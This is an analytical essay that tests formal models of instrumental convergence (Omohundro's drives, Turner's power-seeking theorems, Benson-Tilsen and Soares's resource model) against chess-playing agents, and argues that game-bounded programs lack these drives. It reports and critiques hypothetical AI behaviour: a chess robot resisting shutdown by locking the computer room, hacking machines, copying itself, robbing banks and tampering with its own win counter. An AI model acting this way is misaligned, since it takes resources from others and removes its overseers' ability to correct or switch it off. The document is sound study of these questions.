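# Formal models of convergent instrumental goals applied to agents confined to a game

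## The chess robot argument and what it claims

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, because these are useful for a wide range of final goals. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it to reason about machines whose final goals they do not know in detail. One of its oldest illustrations is the chess-playing robot in *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The paper opens by rejecting the idea that such a robot must be harmless. Omohundro claimed that, unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, break into other machines to make copies of itself, and acquire resources without regard for other people's safety.

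Omohundro explained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that he picked chess because the goal is easy to understand and looks innocent. By then he had reduced the argument to a single conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play any once you are turned off, you should try to stay on. He used similar sentences for the other behaviors. The robot should get more resources if they improve its chess, resist a change of goal that would mean less chess, copy itself if copies mean more chess, and improve its own algorithms. He calls all of these "drives", which the abstract of the 2008 paper explains as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

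### From a goal to a subgoal

The one-sentence version leaves several premises unstated. Omohundro told the story many times, and his tellings together give an argument of roughly this form:

1. The robot has a goal that reaches into the future. In a talk of November 2007, Omohundro made it the total number of games the robot will win. In a later and fuller telling, Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, made it winning as many games as possible against good players.
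2. The robot has a model of the world that includes its own power supply, and according to that model no wins follow once someone pulls the plug.
3. At least one action open to the robot makes it less likely that someone will pull the plug.
4. The robot takes whichever action gives the highest expected number of wins.
5. So the robot protects its plug, unless doing so costs more wins than it saves.

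A robot that only maximizes expected wins can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if it feels no fear and places no value on survival. Suppose it would win 1,000 more games if left alone, but its model gives a 10% chance that the operator will unplug it today, before it has won any of them. Doing nothing then yields 900 expected wins. Locking the door of the computer room takes time in which the robot could have won five games, but it removes the risk. That yields 995 expected wins, so the robot locks the door.

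The subgoal of getting resources has the same structure. More computing power would help Omohundro's robot run its algorithms, and money would let it buy chess books and hire tutors, so it breaks into computers and robs banks. Its goal counts only wins and includes no penalty for robbery.

The robot's behavior depends on how its designers define its goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) points out that a chess robot will have an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is a high number in that register, the robot can raise the number directly without playing chess. Doing so doesn't help if the goal is to win games in the world. Omohundro also says the argument does not apply to "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, though he thinks these are irrelevant to most real systems.

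The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the thesis, calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of the agent's goal being realised for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012). He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. This inference from usefulness to behaviour assumes that the agent can recognise what is useful to it. Bostrom acknowledges this and says that recognition becomes more likely as intelligence rises, which is why he concentrates on hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. He is also wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, for example, since they file because not filing would bring trouble that interferes with their other goals.

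The phrase about situations is the important one for chess. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to preserve itself because, if it is still around later, it can often do something for its goal. He says the value of resources depends on what an agent can do with them, and adds that agents without the technology to turn raw resources into something useful may find that gathering more is not worth the effort. Convergence in his sense therefore depends on both the goals and the environment, and it can fail because of the environment even when the goal is ordinary.

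### The objection from the edge of the board

An ordinary chess program receives a position and returns a legal move. It has no representation of a plug or an operator, and no output that means "lock the door". More computing power only lets it search the game more deeply. The plain objection to Omohundro's argument is that it is false of such programs, however strong they become.

Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project in Utrecht, set out the objection in full in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018). The project doubts that programs have goals in the way people do, but accepts that way of speaking for the sake of argument. Its main point is that the designers of a chess program define the search space, the set of possibilities through which an algorithm looks for a solution, as the game of chess, and define the goal relative to that space. A strategy outside the space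 is then impossible by definition, because the goal has no meaning there. The post also considers the reply that an algorithm could have a wider search space. It argues that this begs the question, and that anyone who teaches chess to a military drone should not be surprised when the drone kills its opponent.

The conclusion seems right for ordinary chess programs, but the reason is slightly off, because a goal that concerns only a small region does not confine an agent's actions to that region. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cares only about what happens within one small volume of space, and argues that it would still have reason to gather resources from far beyond it, to build defences and to compute better ways of using what lies inside. By the same reasoning, an agent could care only about chess positions and still have a use for a second computer, if it could represent one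 and gain access to it. An ordinary program stays within the game because its model and its actions are narrow. Premises 2 and 3 therefore fail for such a program, however one interprets its goal.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a prominent account of how AI systems might come to disempower humanity, restricts its argument to systems with certain properties, including agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero all do this. Strategic awareness requires models broad enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. A strategically aware system could say, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning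 it off. AlphaGo lacks this property because "its models are limited to the Go board". A program can therefore plan extremely well without meeting the conditions of the chess robot argument.

In *The Future of Computing*, an article on the site of his company, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro wrote that the argument "doesn't depend on the task being chess", since any goal that requires physical or computational resources will lead to similar subgoals. In the 2008 talk, he also claimed that different designs, including neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, are all subject to the same pressures. These claims assume an agent that acts in the wider world, so they don't answer the objection, which concerns an agent with the same chess goal but no access to that world. Both his claims and the objection can be correct. Omohundro's own wording also suggests this assumption. In the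 talk he defines an intelligent system as one that pursues its goal "by taking actions in the world", and in the article he describes what the robot will do *if* it learns about the internet.

He also makes a seemingly stronger reply, that an intelligent machine will treat any barrier between itself and its goal as a problem to solve, so trying to confine it is hopeless. This may well be true of a machine that can represent the barrier. But the edge of the chessboard is not a barrier to a chess program, because its list of available moves contains none that lead off the board, so it has nothing to work around. A general-purpose AI agent with access to a computer and instructions to win at chess is different, because its actions include computer commands as well as chess moves.

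### Predictions on the board and off it

The objection describes a kind of agent that this report calls game-bounded, meaning that its states, actions and goal all lie inside one game. An example is a program that takes only chess positions as input and outputs only legal moves.

The first question is whether formal models of instrumental convergence predict anything about the chess robot's moves on the board. Chess has counterparts to the items on Omohundro's list: pieces are a sort of resource, a position with many continuations keeps options open, and checkmate ends the game. A model might imply that agents with very different goals for the game will tend to keep their pieces or delay the end of the game. The second question is whether the models predict anything about the world outside the game, which contains the operator, the power supply and other people's computers.

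Showing that a chess program avoids checkmate would not be evidence that it would also avoid being shut down. Checkmate is a final position, which ends the game, but the program keeps running and can start another. In a shutdown state the agent itself is off, and the rules of chess contain no such state. Anyone who calls both of them "death" can move from a fact about good chess to a conclusion about off switches without noticing.

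Moves in the game can still affect the world outside it, because people see them. For example, a brilliant game may persuade the owner to buy a faster computer. But an agent with no representation of the owner cannot choose a move to bring that about.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Models of both kinds of prediction use terms from decision processes. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts. The other terms are easiest to explain with the example of a traveller crossing a town on foot.

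A *state* describes everything about the situation that is relevant to what can happen next. For the traveller, it is the street corner where she stands. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as taking one of the streets that leave the corner. A rule gives the next state from the current state and the action, or gives probabilities for the next state if chance is involved. The states, actions and rule together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends on nothing earlier than the current one.

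The *reward* represents her goal. It is a number for each corner that measures how good it is for her to be there. A *policy* specifies which street to take from every corner in town, including corners she may never visit. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy improves on, given the rewards, and there may be several. Policies are judged only by the rewards, so if the rewards favour losing at chess, an optimal policy loses as reliably as the opponent permits.

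The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. A reward that comes n steps later is multiplied by γⁿ. Suppose the traveller can have a reward of 8 now or a reward of 10 two steps later, but not both. With γ = 0.9, the later reward counts for 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the optimal policy is to walk on. With γ = 0.5, it counts for only 2.5, so she should take the 8. In Russell's description of reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward function and a discount rate, and learns a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

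In this vocabulary the disagreement between Omohundro and his critics becomes a disagreement about which decision process to write down.

| | Omohundro's chess robot | Game-bounded agent |
|---|---|---|
| States | Situations in the world, including one with the plug pulled | Chess positions |
| Actions | Whatever its body and connections allow | Legal moves |
| Reward | Games won over the whole future | The result of the current game |
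| Switched off | A state with no further wins | No such state |

Working out what follows for the game-bounded agent requires writing chess as an MDP, including a rule for the opponent's replies. The assumptions of the two main formal models can then be checked against that MDP one at a time. These models are the resource model of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Omohundro welcomed in 2016 as a great start, and the power-seeking theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues. Results about many possible goals or perfect play don't settle what happens with chess programs, which have a single goal and rely on limited search and training, so the analysis next has to include that goal and those limits. It then makes sense to add what Omohundro's robot has and chess lacks, namely an off switch, further games to play and resources that other parties also use, and to compare the predictions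 with the recorded behaviour of game-playing programs.

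## Writing chess as a decision process

Anyone who writes chess as an MDP has to decide what a state is, who chooses the opponent's moves in a model with a single agent, and what happens to that agent after checkmate, because the rules of chess don't settle these questions. The decisions matter because the power-seeking theorems compare the outcomes an agent can reach, and different ways of writing the game can give different numbers of outcomes.

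*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) assumes a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a fixed rule for the next state and a reward for each state. The discount rate can be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent's policy depends only on the current state. Chess can meet all these conditions, though some take a little work.

### What a state has to contain

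A chess state must include whose turn it is and whether castling or en passant is available, because the arrangement of pieces alone doesn't settle either. Castling, the joint move of king and rook, is legal only if neither piece has moved before. An en passant capture, in which a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to stand beside it, is legal only on the next move. Accordingly, *Article 9* of the international chess federation (FIDE) rules, which deals with draws, treats two positions as the same only if the same player has the move, the same kinds of pieces stand on the same squares, and both players have the same possible moves.

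The state must also include some of the game's history, because two of the drawing rules depend on it. A game is drawn when the same position has occurred five times, or when each player has made 75 moves without a pawn move or a capture. If a player can bring back an earlier position by returning a rook to its old square, that move ends the game if the position has already occurred four times, but not if it has occurred only three times. The board and the legal moves before the rook move are the same in both cases, so a model that records only these can't determine the next state.

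The remedy is to include counters in the state. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) uses a counter h for the number of single moves since the last pawn move or capture, which runs from 0 to 149 while the game is in progress. The repetition rule also requires a list of earlier positions, but the list can restart after every pawn move or capture, since later play cannot undo either. The list therefore never holds more than 150 positions, and the number of states is finite, though enormous.

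A cruder remedy is to use the entire history as the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) does this for repeated games and points out that the result is exact but of little practical use, because the number of states grows exponentially. Some games need no memory. In the tic-tac-toe variant of *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022), for instance, no position can occur twice in a game.

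Researchers often leave the counters out. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) study when a computer should correct a human player's move, and they use only the board position as the state. This is probably harmless for their purpose, because the counters seldom decide a game between people. It would be a problem here, because without the counters the model would let two players shuffle their pieces forever, which the real rules forbid.

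Dropping the repetition list is partly justified for agents that want to win. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* proves that repetition rules don't change the result of chess under perfect play, since a player with a winning strategy never needs to allow a draw by repetition. But the power-seeking theorems cover many other goals, including reaching a particular drawn position, and for those goals a draw by repetition is an additional outcome.

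The actions also need a small adjustment, because Turner and colleagues' definition makes the same actions available in every state, whereas the legal moves in chess change from one position to the next. One can keep a single list of moves and, in each position, treat every illegal move as another name for some legal one. This gives the agent no new options.

### The opponent

In a single-agent MDP, the opponent's replies have to be part of the rule for the next state. *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (2019) describes the usual method of ignoring every state where the opponent is to move and treating its moves as part of the environment. Each step is then the agent's move followed by the opponent's reply. The next state is certain if the opponent always answers a given position the same way, but if it picks among several replies with fixed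 probabilities, the possible next states have those probabilities.

According to Garrido-Merchán, the agent faces an MDP only as long as the opponent's policy stays fixed. The description fails when the opponent is learning, because the opponent may later reply differently to the same move in the same position. This applies to AlphaZero's training, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), in which Silver, Hubert and colleagues had one program choose the moves for both sides while they continually updated its network. The single-agent model fits a match against a program that is no longer being trained better than it fits that training run.

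The alternative is a zero-sum Markov game, in which a second player also chooses and one player's gain is the other's loss. Since chess players take turns, a position's value to the agent is the highest the agent can reach when it is the agent's turn, and the lowest the opponent can force when it is the opponent's. Chess programs use this symmetry. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) train a network that scores a position from 0 to 1 for the player to move, so they subtract the next position's score from 1 to get the score for the player who just moved.

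The two-player version has a strong advantage because it shows what a player can guarantee against any opponent, whereas a result against one fixed opponent may only show that the opponent is weak. In a small game analyzed by Garrido-Merchán, one player gets 6.71 against a particular fixed opponent but can guarantee only 4.74 against one that replies as well as possible.

The power-seeking theorems need a fixed opponent, both because they model a single agent and because they vary the reward function while keeping the environment the same. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's reward is the negative of the agent's, so changing the agent's goal also changes the opponent's goal and its replies. Those replies are part of the agent's environment, so the goals could no longer be compared within a single environment. Fixing the replies solves this, but every result then holds for that opponent and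 perhaps for no other.

### How a game ends

Under FIDE (2023), the rules now in force, a move can end the game immediately in five ways:

- checkmate, which wins the game
- stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move and is not in check
- a dead position, a draw because no series of legal moves could lead to checkmate by either side
- the fifth occurrence of the same position
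- 75 moves by each player without a pawn move or a capture, unless the last of them gives checkmate

FIDE has a draft of new rules, but its council sent it to a working group for more discussion in August 2026. The decisions that FIDE (2026) has listed since then do not include an approval.

A game can also end when a player resigns or runs out of time, or when both players agree to a draw. A player can choose to claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, or after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. A model of chess positions and legal moves can omit all of these endings, because the five automatic ones are enough to stop every game.

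Each of the 16 pawns in chess can move at most six times, so a game contains at most 96 pawn moves. It contains at most 30 captures, since kings are never captured. Together, these moves number at most 126 and divide the game into at most 127 stretches. The 75-move rule limits each stretch to 150 plies (a ply is a single move by one player), so a game lasts at most 127 × 150 = 19,050 plies.

*The maximum length of a chess game under the 2023 FIDE Laws* (2026) finds that the exact limit is 17,697 plies, or 8,848 moves by each player and one more by White. This is lower than 19,050 partly because pawns have to capture to get past one another, so some moves count both as pawn moves and as captures. Before July 2014 there was no limit, because both drawing rules applied only if a player claimed the draw.

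In the MDP, each final position becomes a terminal state, which Turner and colleagues define as a state in which every action leads back to the same state. The mathematical process has no last step, so an agent that has given checkmate stays in that position from then on. Since every game ends, every policy reaches some final position, and in the average-reward case the agent's only choice is which final position to end in.

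The model should keep different final positions as separate states. If every finished game led to one common "game over" state, all policies would end in the same place, and the agent would have nothing to choose between in the average-reward case. For the video game Pac-Man, Turner and colleagues use a "game over" state that still shows the final configuration, so different endings remain different states. If the counters remain part of a final position, however, the same checkmate on move 40 and on move 41 may count as two outcomes. It seems more sensible to drop the counters once the game has ended, because they can no longer affect anything.

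### Reward and discounting

Chess programs usually receive one reward per game. Silver and colleagues score the last position −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, while Narayanan and colleagues use 0, 0.5 and 1. *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* sets every reward after the game ends to zero.

The theorems require something else. They attach reward to states, and an agent that remains in a final position collects that position's reward at every step. With discounting, the two arrangements can be made to agree. A reward of 1 − γ at every step from step n onward is worth

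(1 − γ)(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + …) = γⁿ,

which is exactly what a single reward of 1 at step n is worth. With γ = 0.9, for example, a steady 0.1 per step replaces a single payment of 1.

With average reward, a single reward of 1 for winning averages 1/N over N steps. This approaches 0 as N grows, so winning and losing would be equally good. Giving the reward at every step after the win avoids the problem, since a policy that wins by checkmate then averages 1 in the long run, while a policy that loses averages 0.

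Discounting also determines whether speed matters. Without it, a win in ten moves and a win in sixty are worth the same, so an optimal agent may take the slower one. If γ = 0.99 for each of the agent's moves, the quicker win is worth about 0.90 and the slower one about 0.55.

Discounting can also produce behaviour that looks like an urge to survive. If a loss scores −1, then losing after ten moves is worth −0.90 and losing after sixty is worth −0.55, so an agent that is bound to lose will drag the game out. If a loss scores 0, the agent has no reason to delay it. A chess program that puts off checkmate may therefore do so only because its designers gave a loss a negative score instead of zero.

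### What the model leaves out

The states of this MDP are chess positions with their counters. None of them represents a power switch, a processor, an operator or a later game, so no theorem about the model applies to these things.

A terminal state in an MDP is one where every action leads back to the same state. It can represent a lost game or a dead battery, depending on what the modeller meant by it, so readers of Turner and colleagues' paper can easily confuse a final position with the program's shutdown. Turner and colleagues remark that an agent's MDP often represents shutdown with a terminal state, and they conclude that policies which are optimal for average reward tend to avoid it. That is a fair reading if the modeller has included a state that represents shutdown.

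Terminal states in chess include the checkmates that the agent delivers, so reaching one does not amount to the agent's death. Representing the program's shutdown requires an extra state and an event that leads to it, which the later model with an off switch covers.

### The example position

A full game has too many states to work through by hand, but the position below has only six reachable final positions once Black's replies are fixed. The agent plays White and is to move. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's, with K for king, N for knight and P for pawn.

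```
8   . . . N . . . k
7   . p . P p . p P
6   . . . . P p P .
5   . . p . . P p K
4   . . P . . . P .
3   . . . . . . . .
2   . . . . . . . .
1   . . . . . . . .
    a b c d e f g h
```

The position is odd but legal. White's pawns need five captures to reach these squares, and Black has lost nine pieces and pawns. Black's last move could have been moving the king from g8 to h8 to escape a check from the pawn on h7. The counters are too low to matter.

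White has exactly three legal moves, all with the knight. The pawns are blocked and have nothing to capture. The king cannot move because its own pawns occupy g4 and g6, Black's pawns guard h4 and h6, and the black pawn on g5 is defended from f6. Black can move only the pawn on b7.

- **Knight to f7** gives check. Black's king has no escape and nothing can take the knight, so this is checkmate.
- **Knight takes b7** removes the only black pawn that could move. Black is not in check, so this is stalemate.
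- **Knight to c6** lets the game continue. Black can take the knight or push the b-pawn one or two squares, and the fixed policy is to take it.

After that capture, the black pawn is stuck on c6 behind another black pawn. The knight has also cleared the way for White's pawn on d7, which can advance to d8 and must then become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. These four promotions are White's only legal moves. A queen or rook gives checkmate along the top row. A bishop or knight gives no check and leaves Black without a legal move, which is stalemate.

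| State | How White reaches it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Knight to f7 | Checkmate |
| D1 | Knight takes b7 | Stalemate |
| M2 | Knight to c6, then promotion to a queen | Checkmate |
| M3 | Knight to c6, then promotion to a rook | Checkmate |
| D2 | Knight to c6, then promotion to a bishop | Stalemate |
| D3 | Knight to c6, then promotion to a knight | Stalemate |

Together with the starting position and the position after Black takes the knight, this makes an MDP of eight states, small enough for the later calculations to cover completely. Fixing Black's reply does not make winning any easier, because if Black pushes the b-pawn instead, White can still promote to a queen with checkmate. It does matter for other goals, because after a pawn push White would still have a knight to move and could reach many more final positions.

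## Testing the resource-acquisition model on chess

Omohundro argued informally that agents with almost any goal will gather resources, because more resources help with almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model in which a version of this claim follows from stated conditions. They warn that readers who find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems are still useful because their conditions are explicit, so one can check whether chess meets them. They also need a separate test because, as Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, they do not build on the model of Turner and colleagues, as most other power-seeking theorems do.

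Benson-Tilsen and Soares use chess to illustrate the kind of prediction they mean. Someone playing a far stronger program cannot predict its next move but can predict that it will win. Similarly, they argue, one can predict without knowing a very capable agent's plans that it will amass resources. The claim about chess is right, but it concerns only the result of the game. Whether one can also predict anything about resources for a chess player depends on the details of the model.

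### Regions, resources and the final state

The model's universe has a finite number of regions, each in one of finitely many states. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. A region's current state and the agent's action there fully determine its next state.

Resources connect the regions. At each step, the agent allocates some of its resources to regions and keeps the rest. It cannot use one resource in two regions at once. The resources in a region determine which actions the agent can take there, but the action HALT needs no resources, so it is always available. Each region then returns a set of resources, which may be smaller or larger than what the agent put in. The agent starts the next step with these and the resources it kept. The definition of a resource is broad enough to include a machine or a technique that makes a new action possible.

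A strategy lists all the actions and allocations, and it ends with HALT in every region. Its value is the sum of the regional utilities in the final state:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent follows a strategy with the highest value among all those that the rules and its resources permit. Several strategies may tie, and the model leaves open which of them the agent picks.

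In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) restates the model with utility added up over all time steps, which can change what the agent does. In the example position, White can give checkmate at once with the knight or one move later by promoting a pawn. These are equally good if only the final state's utility counts, but the quicker checkmate is better if utility is added up over a fixed number of steps, because the agent then spends one more step in a won position.

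### Cheap lunches and three theorems

The theorems rely on a few definitions:

- A **null action** returns nothing except resources that the agent put in. It may be useful within its own region, but it supplies nothing new for use elsewhere.
- The agent is **indifferent** to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. Anything it does there is then purely a means to something else.
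- A **cheap lunch** is a course of action in one region in which every action returns all the resources it used and at least one action also returns something new. If it needs no resources at all, it is a free lunch.
- A cheap lunch is **compatible** with a plan for the other regions if it only ever uses resources that the plan leaves idle.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the "cheap lunch" with solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter because it requires each action to return everything it used. Building a panel today and recovering the energy next year would qualify only if the modeller treated the whole project as a single action.

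**Theorem 1.** If the agent is indifferent to a region and some optimal strategy is compatible with a cheap lunch there, then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action in that region.

The proof starts with an optimal strategy and, if it has only null actions in the region, replaces them with the cheap lunch. The lunch uses idle resources and returns them all, so everything outside the region goes on as before, and the agent doesn't care what happens inside the region. The new strategy is therefore also optimal.

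This conclusion is weak because the old strategy, which took nothing from the region, remains optimal, and the agent has no reason to prefer one strategy over the other.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, and let u be the most utility it can get from the other regions without new resources from that one. If a compatible cheap lunch in the region supplies the resources for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than u, then all optimal strategies include a non-null action in the region.

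In the proof, a strategy that gains nothing from the region earns at most u elsewhere, plus a constant contributed by the region itself. Combining the lunch with the better plan earns more than u, plus the same constant. The first kind of strategy therefore cannot be optimal, so the agent must take something from the region.

**Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent cares about the region, but the region's best and worst states differ in utility by at most Δ. If the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold and the plan elsewhere is worth more than u + Δ, then every optimal strategy again includes a non-null action in the region.

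At worst, the lunch turns the region from its best state into its worst, which costs Δ. The gain elsewhere is larger than that.

Whether all optimal strategies take resources, or only some, depends entirely on whether the resources make a better outcome possible. Even then, the agent may need only one non-null action. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work, says that highly capable agents "nearly always" try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, if the benefit outweighs the cost. An example in the paper supports the claim about seizing all resources, but the theorems do not.

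### A small Bit Universe

In that example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. At each step, it can burn at most one bit and change at most one bit in each region. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

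Suppose there are two regions of three bits each. The agent gives weight 1 to the first region, where all three bits are 0, and weight 0 to the second. It starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves the second region alone, it has to get its energy from the first. It can burn one bit there and use the energy to turn another into a 1. The remaining 0 is then useless, because burning it would leave nothing to change, so the final utility is 1. If the agent instead burns all three bits in the second region, it can change all three bits in the first and reach a utility of 3.

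| Bits burned in the second region | Highest utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |

Theorem 2 applies with u = 1 and a plan worth 3, so every optimal strategy burns at least one bit in the second region. The table gives a stronger result, since the only way to reach 3 is to burn every bit there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove something similar for Bit Universes of any size. If the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the neglected region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of the neglected bits or all but one.

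Theorem 3 becomes relevant if the agent cares somewhat about the second region. If that region's three bits start as 1s and each has weight w, burning none yields 1 + 3w, burning one yields 2 + 2w, burning two yields 2 + w, and burning all three yields 3. The agent burns all three if w is below 1/2, one if w is between 1/2 and 1, and none if w is above 1. The theorem guarantees some burning only when 3 > 1 + 3w, or w < 2/3, so its condition is sufficient but not necessary for burning.

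The case of w above 1 is also an exception to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's remark that the agent in this toy model does not leave the region alone, whatever its values are. The agent does leave the region alone if the bits are already as it wants them and it values them enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had in mind a region where people live, whose arrangement would be unlikely to match the agent's values so closely.

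Taking resources is useful in the Bit Universe because energy from one region works equally well in another, spare energy does no harm, and a little more energy can often set one more bit to 1. Chess would need comparable features for taking resources to be useful there too.

### The board as the only region

The most direct translation treats the whole chessboard as a single region. Its states are positions with their counters, and its actions are legal moves. Since the model has no chance events, the opponent must always answer a given position with the same move, as Black does in the example position. Chess players cannot stop mid-game without consequences, but the definitions do not fix what HALT does to a region, so it can stand for resignation before the game ends and for doing nothing afterwards.

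None of the theorems applies to this setup. Theorems 1 and 2 require a region to which the agent is indifferent. This setup has only one region, and an agent indifferent to it would have no goal, so every strategy would be optimal. Theorem 3 allows the agent to care about the region, but it requires a plan in other regions that gains more than Δ, and there are no other regions.

The model still implies that the agent reaches a final position it values most. If White wants to win in the example position, it will end in one of the three checkmates. If it most wants the stalemate that follows when the knight takes the pawn on b7, it will make that capture instead. These results only apply the definition of the agent to a small case, so they don't show a tendency that agents with different goals would share.

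### The board and the machine room

Suppose we add a second region, the room containing the computer, and put some idle processors there. A program whose utility depends only on the board is indifferent to the room. This indifference is the condition that was missing when the board was the only region.

An ordinary chess program can do nothing in the machine room, so its only action there is HALT, which is null and returns no processors. There is therefore no cheap lunch, and the theorems still do not apply. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent may have only ineffective actions in a distant region until it obtains and spends certain resources, such as those needed for space travel. But no chess move yields a resource that would open the machine room.

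The room is safe only because the program has no actions that affect it, since an agent indifferent to the room has no reason to spare it. Suppose we give the program one extra action, which claims an idle processor. The program would gain a new resource without using any up, which is a free lunch, so by Theorem 1 some optimal strategy claims the processor. Omohundro's robot would certainly claim it, to play better chess. In the model, however, the program has no more reason to claim the processor than to leave it.

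### Why a perfect player has no use for computing power

Theorem 2 would give the program a reason to acquire the processor, but it applies only if the processor makes a better outcome on the board possible. In the model, resources do this by making new actions available, and the legal moves in chess are the same whether a program has one processor or a thousand. The processor also can't help the program choose better moves, because the model defines the agent as already following the best feasible strategy. In the example position, the program can give checkmate at once with the hardware it has. If the best possible result against the opponent's fixed replies were a draw, more hardware would not produce a win.

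Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines three grades of convergence that are useful for assessing this result. Suppose an agent with randomly generated goals has to choose between two situations. A ranking of the situations is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is practically certain to. Tarsney suggests that a preference for computing power could be absolutely convergent if computing power made an agent more effective at pursuing any end, though he adds that this involves quite a bit of idealization. A perfect chess player can reach the same outcomes with or without the processor, so the preference for the processor is only weakly convergent.

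Letting hardware determine which moves the program can make would change the answer. Suppose that with one processor the program can only take the pawn on b7, which is stalemate, and that a second processor makes the checkmating knight move available. Every optimal strategy now claims the second processor. But the agent claims it because it already knows that the knight move is checkmate, which a weak program would need the processor to find out. A real program would have to value computing power without knowing which move it would discover, and the model cannot represent that ignorance.

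Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that assuming an agent can maximize expected utility means assuming it is more or less omniscient. They add that their model may have little bearing on what particular limited algorithms will find, and that it is not suited to predicting when such an algorithm would start gathering resources. They hope that a model of limited reasoners would reveal further convergent goals, including acquiring computing power and information about logical truths that are hard to compute. The best move in a chess position is such a truth, because the rules and the opponent's policy determine it completely and the only obstacle to knowing it is the amount of calculation required.

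They suggest a crude substitute in which the agent normally has effective actions only once every hundred turns, and certain resources let it act more often. This doesn't help with a single game of chess, because the players alternate turns and a faster computer doesn't give its owner an extra one.

The machine room also illustrates another limit that Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, which is that the agent in their model stands outside its environment. If the room contained the processor running the program, and someone smashed it, the model's agent would carry on choosing moves as before. They say that a modeller can add a rule under which certain states of certain regions deprive the agent of all effective actions from then on, and call this its death, but they consider such additions somewhat ad hoc. Any prediction about self-preservation therefore depends on a rule that the modeller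 has added.

### Pieces as resources

Chess players have their own notion of resources, which they call material. The model fits material poorly in the example position. White's only capture, taking the b7 pawn with the knight, is also the only first move after which White can no longer force a win. One winning line starts by sacrificing the knight.

An obvious encoding treats each of the 64 squares as a region and the agent's own pieces as its resources. Under this encoding, there are no cheap lunches. A capture removes an enemy piece but gives the captor no new piece, so it is a null action. Promotion yields a new piece but removes the pawn, so it does not return everything it used. If material were counted in points instead, with a pawn worth one and a queen nine, promotion to a queen would return the original point and eight more. However, points do not determine which moves are available,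 since nine pawns have the same total as a queen but cannot move like one.

The squares are not independent either. In the model, what happens in a region depends only on that region and the agent's action there, whereas a rook can cross the board only if the squares in between are empty. Combinatorial game theory analyses a position by splitting it into separate parts, and Elkies ran into this problem when he applied it to chess in *On numbers and endgames*. He writes that the board is too small and that some pieces influence too much of it. Even a division into two weakly interacting halves, such as an attack on one side and a counterattack on the other, usually breaks down within a few moves.

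Elkies did find endgames in which the values of separate parts of the board can be added together. In one of them, the kings and two pawns are locked together so that whoever has to move a king loses. The result depends on how many spare moves, meaning harmless pawn moves elsewhere, each player has left. White has one on one file and four on another, while Black has two, so White is ahead by 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 and wins whoever moves first. This is as close as chess comes to the model's separate regions, and spare moves look like a better candidate for a resource than pieces do. But a spare move is gone once a player has made it, so it cannot be part of a cheap lunch. A player also moves in only one part of the board per turn, while the model's agent acts in every region at once. Finally, a lead of three spare moves is no better than a lead of one, since either wins the game.

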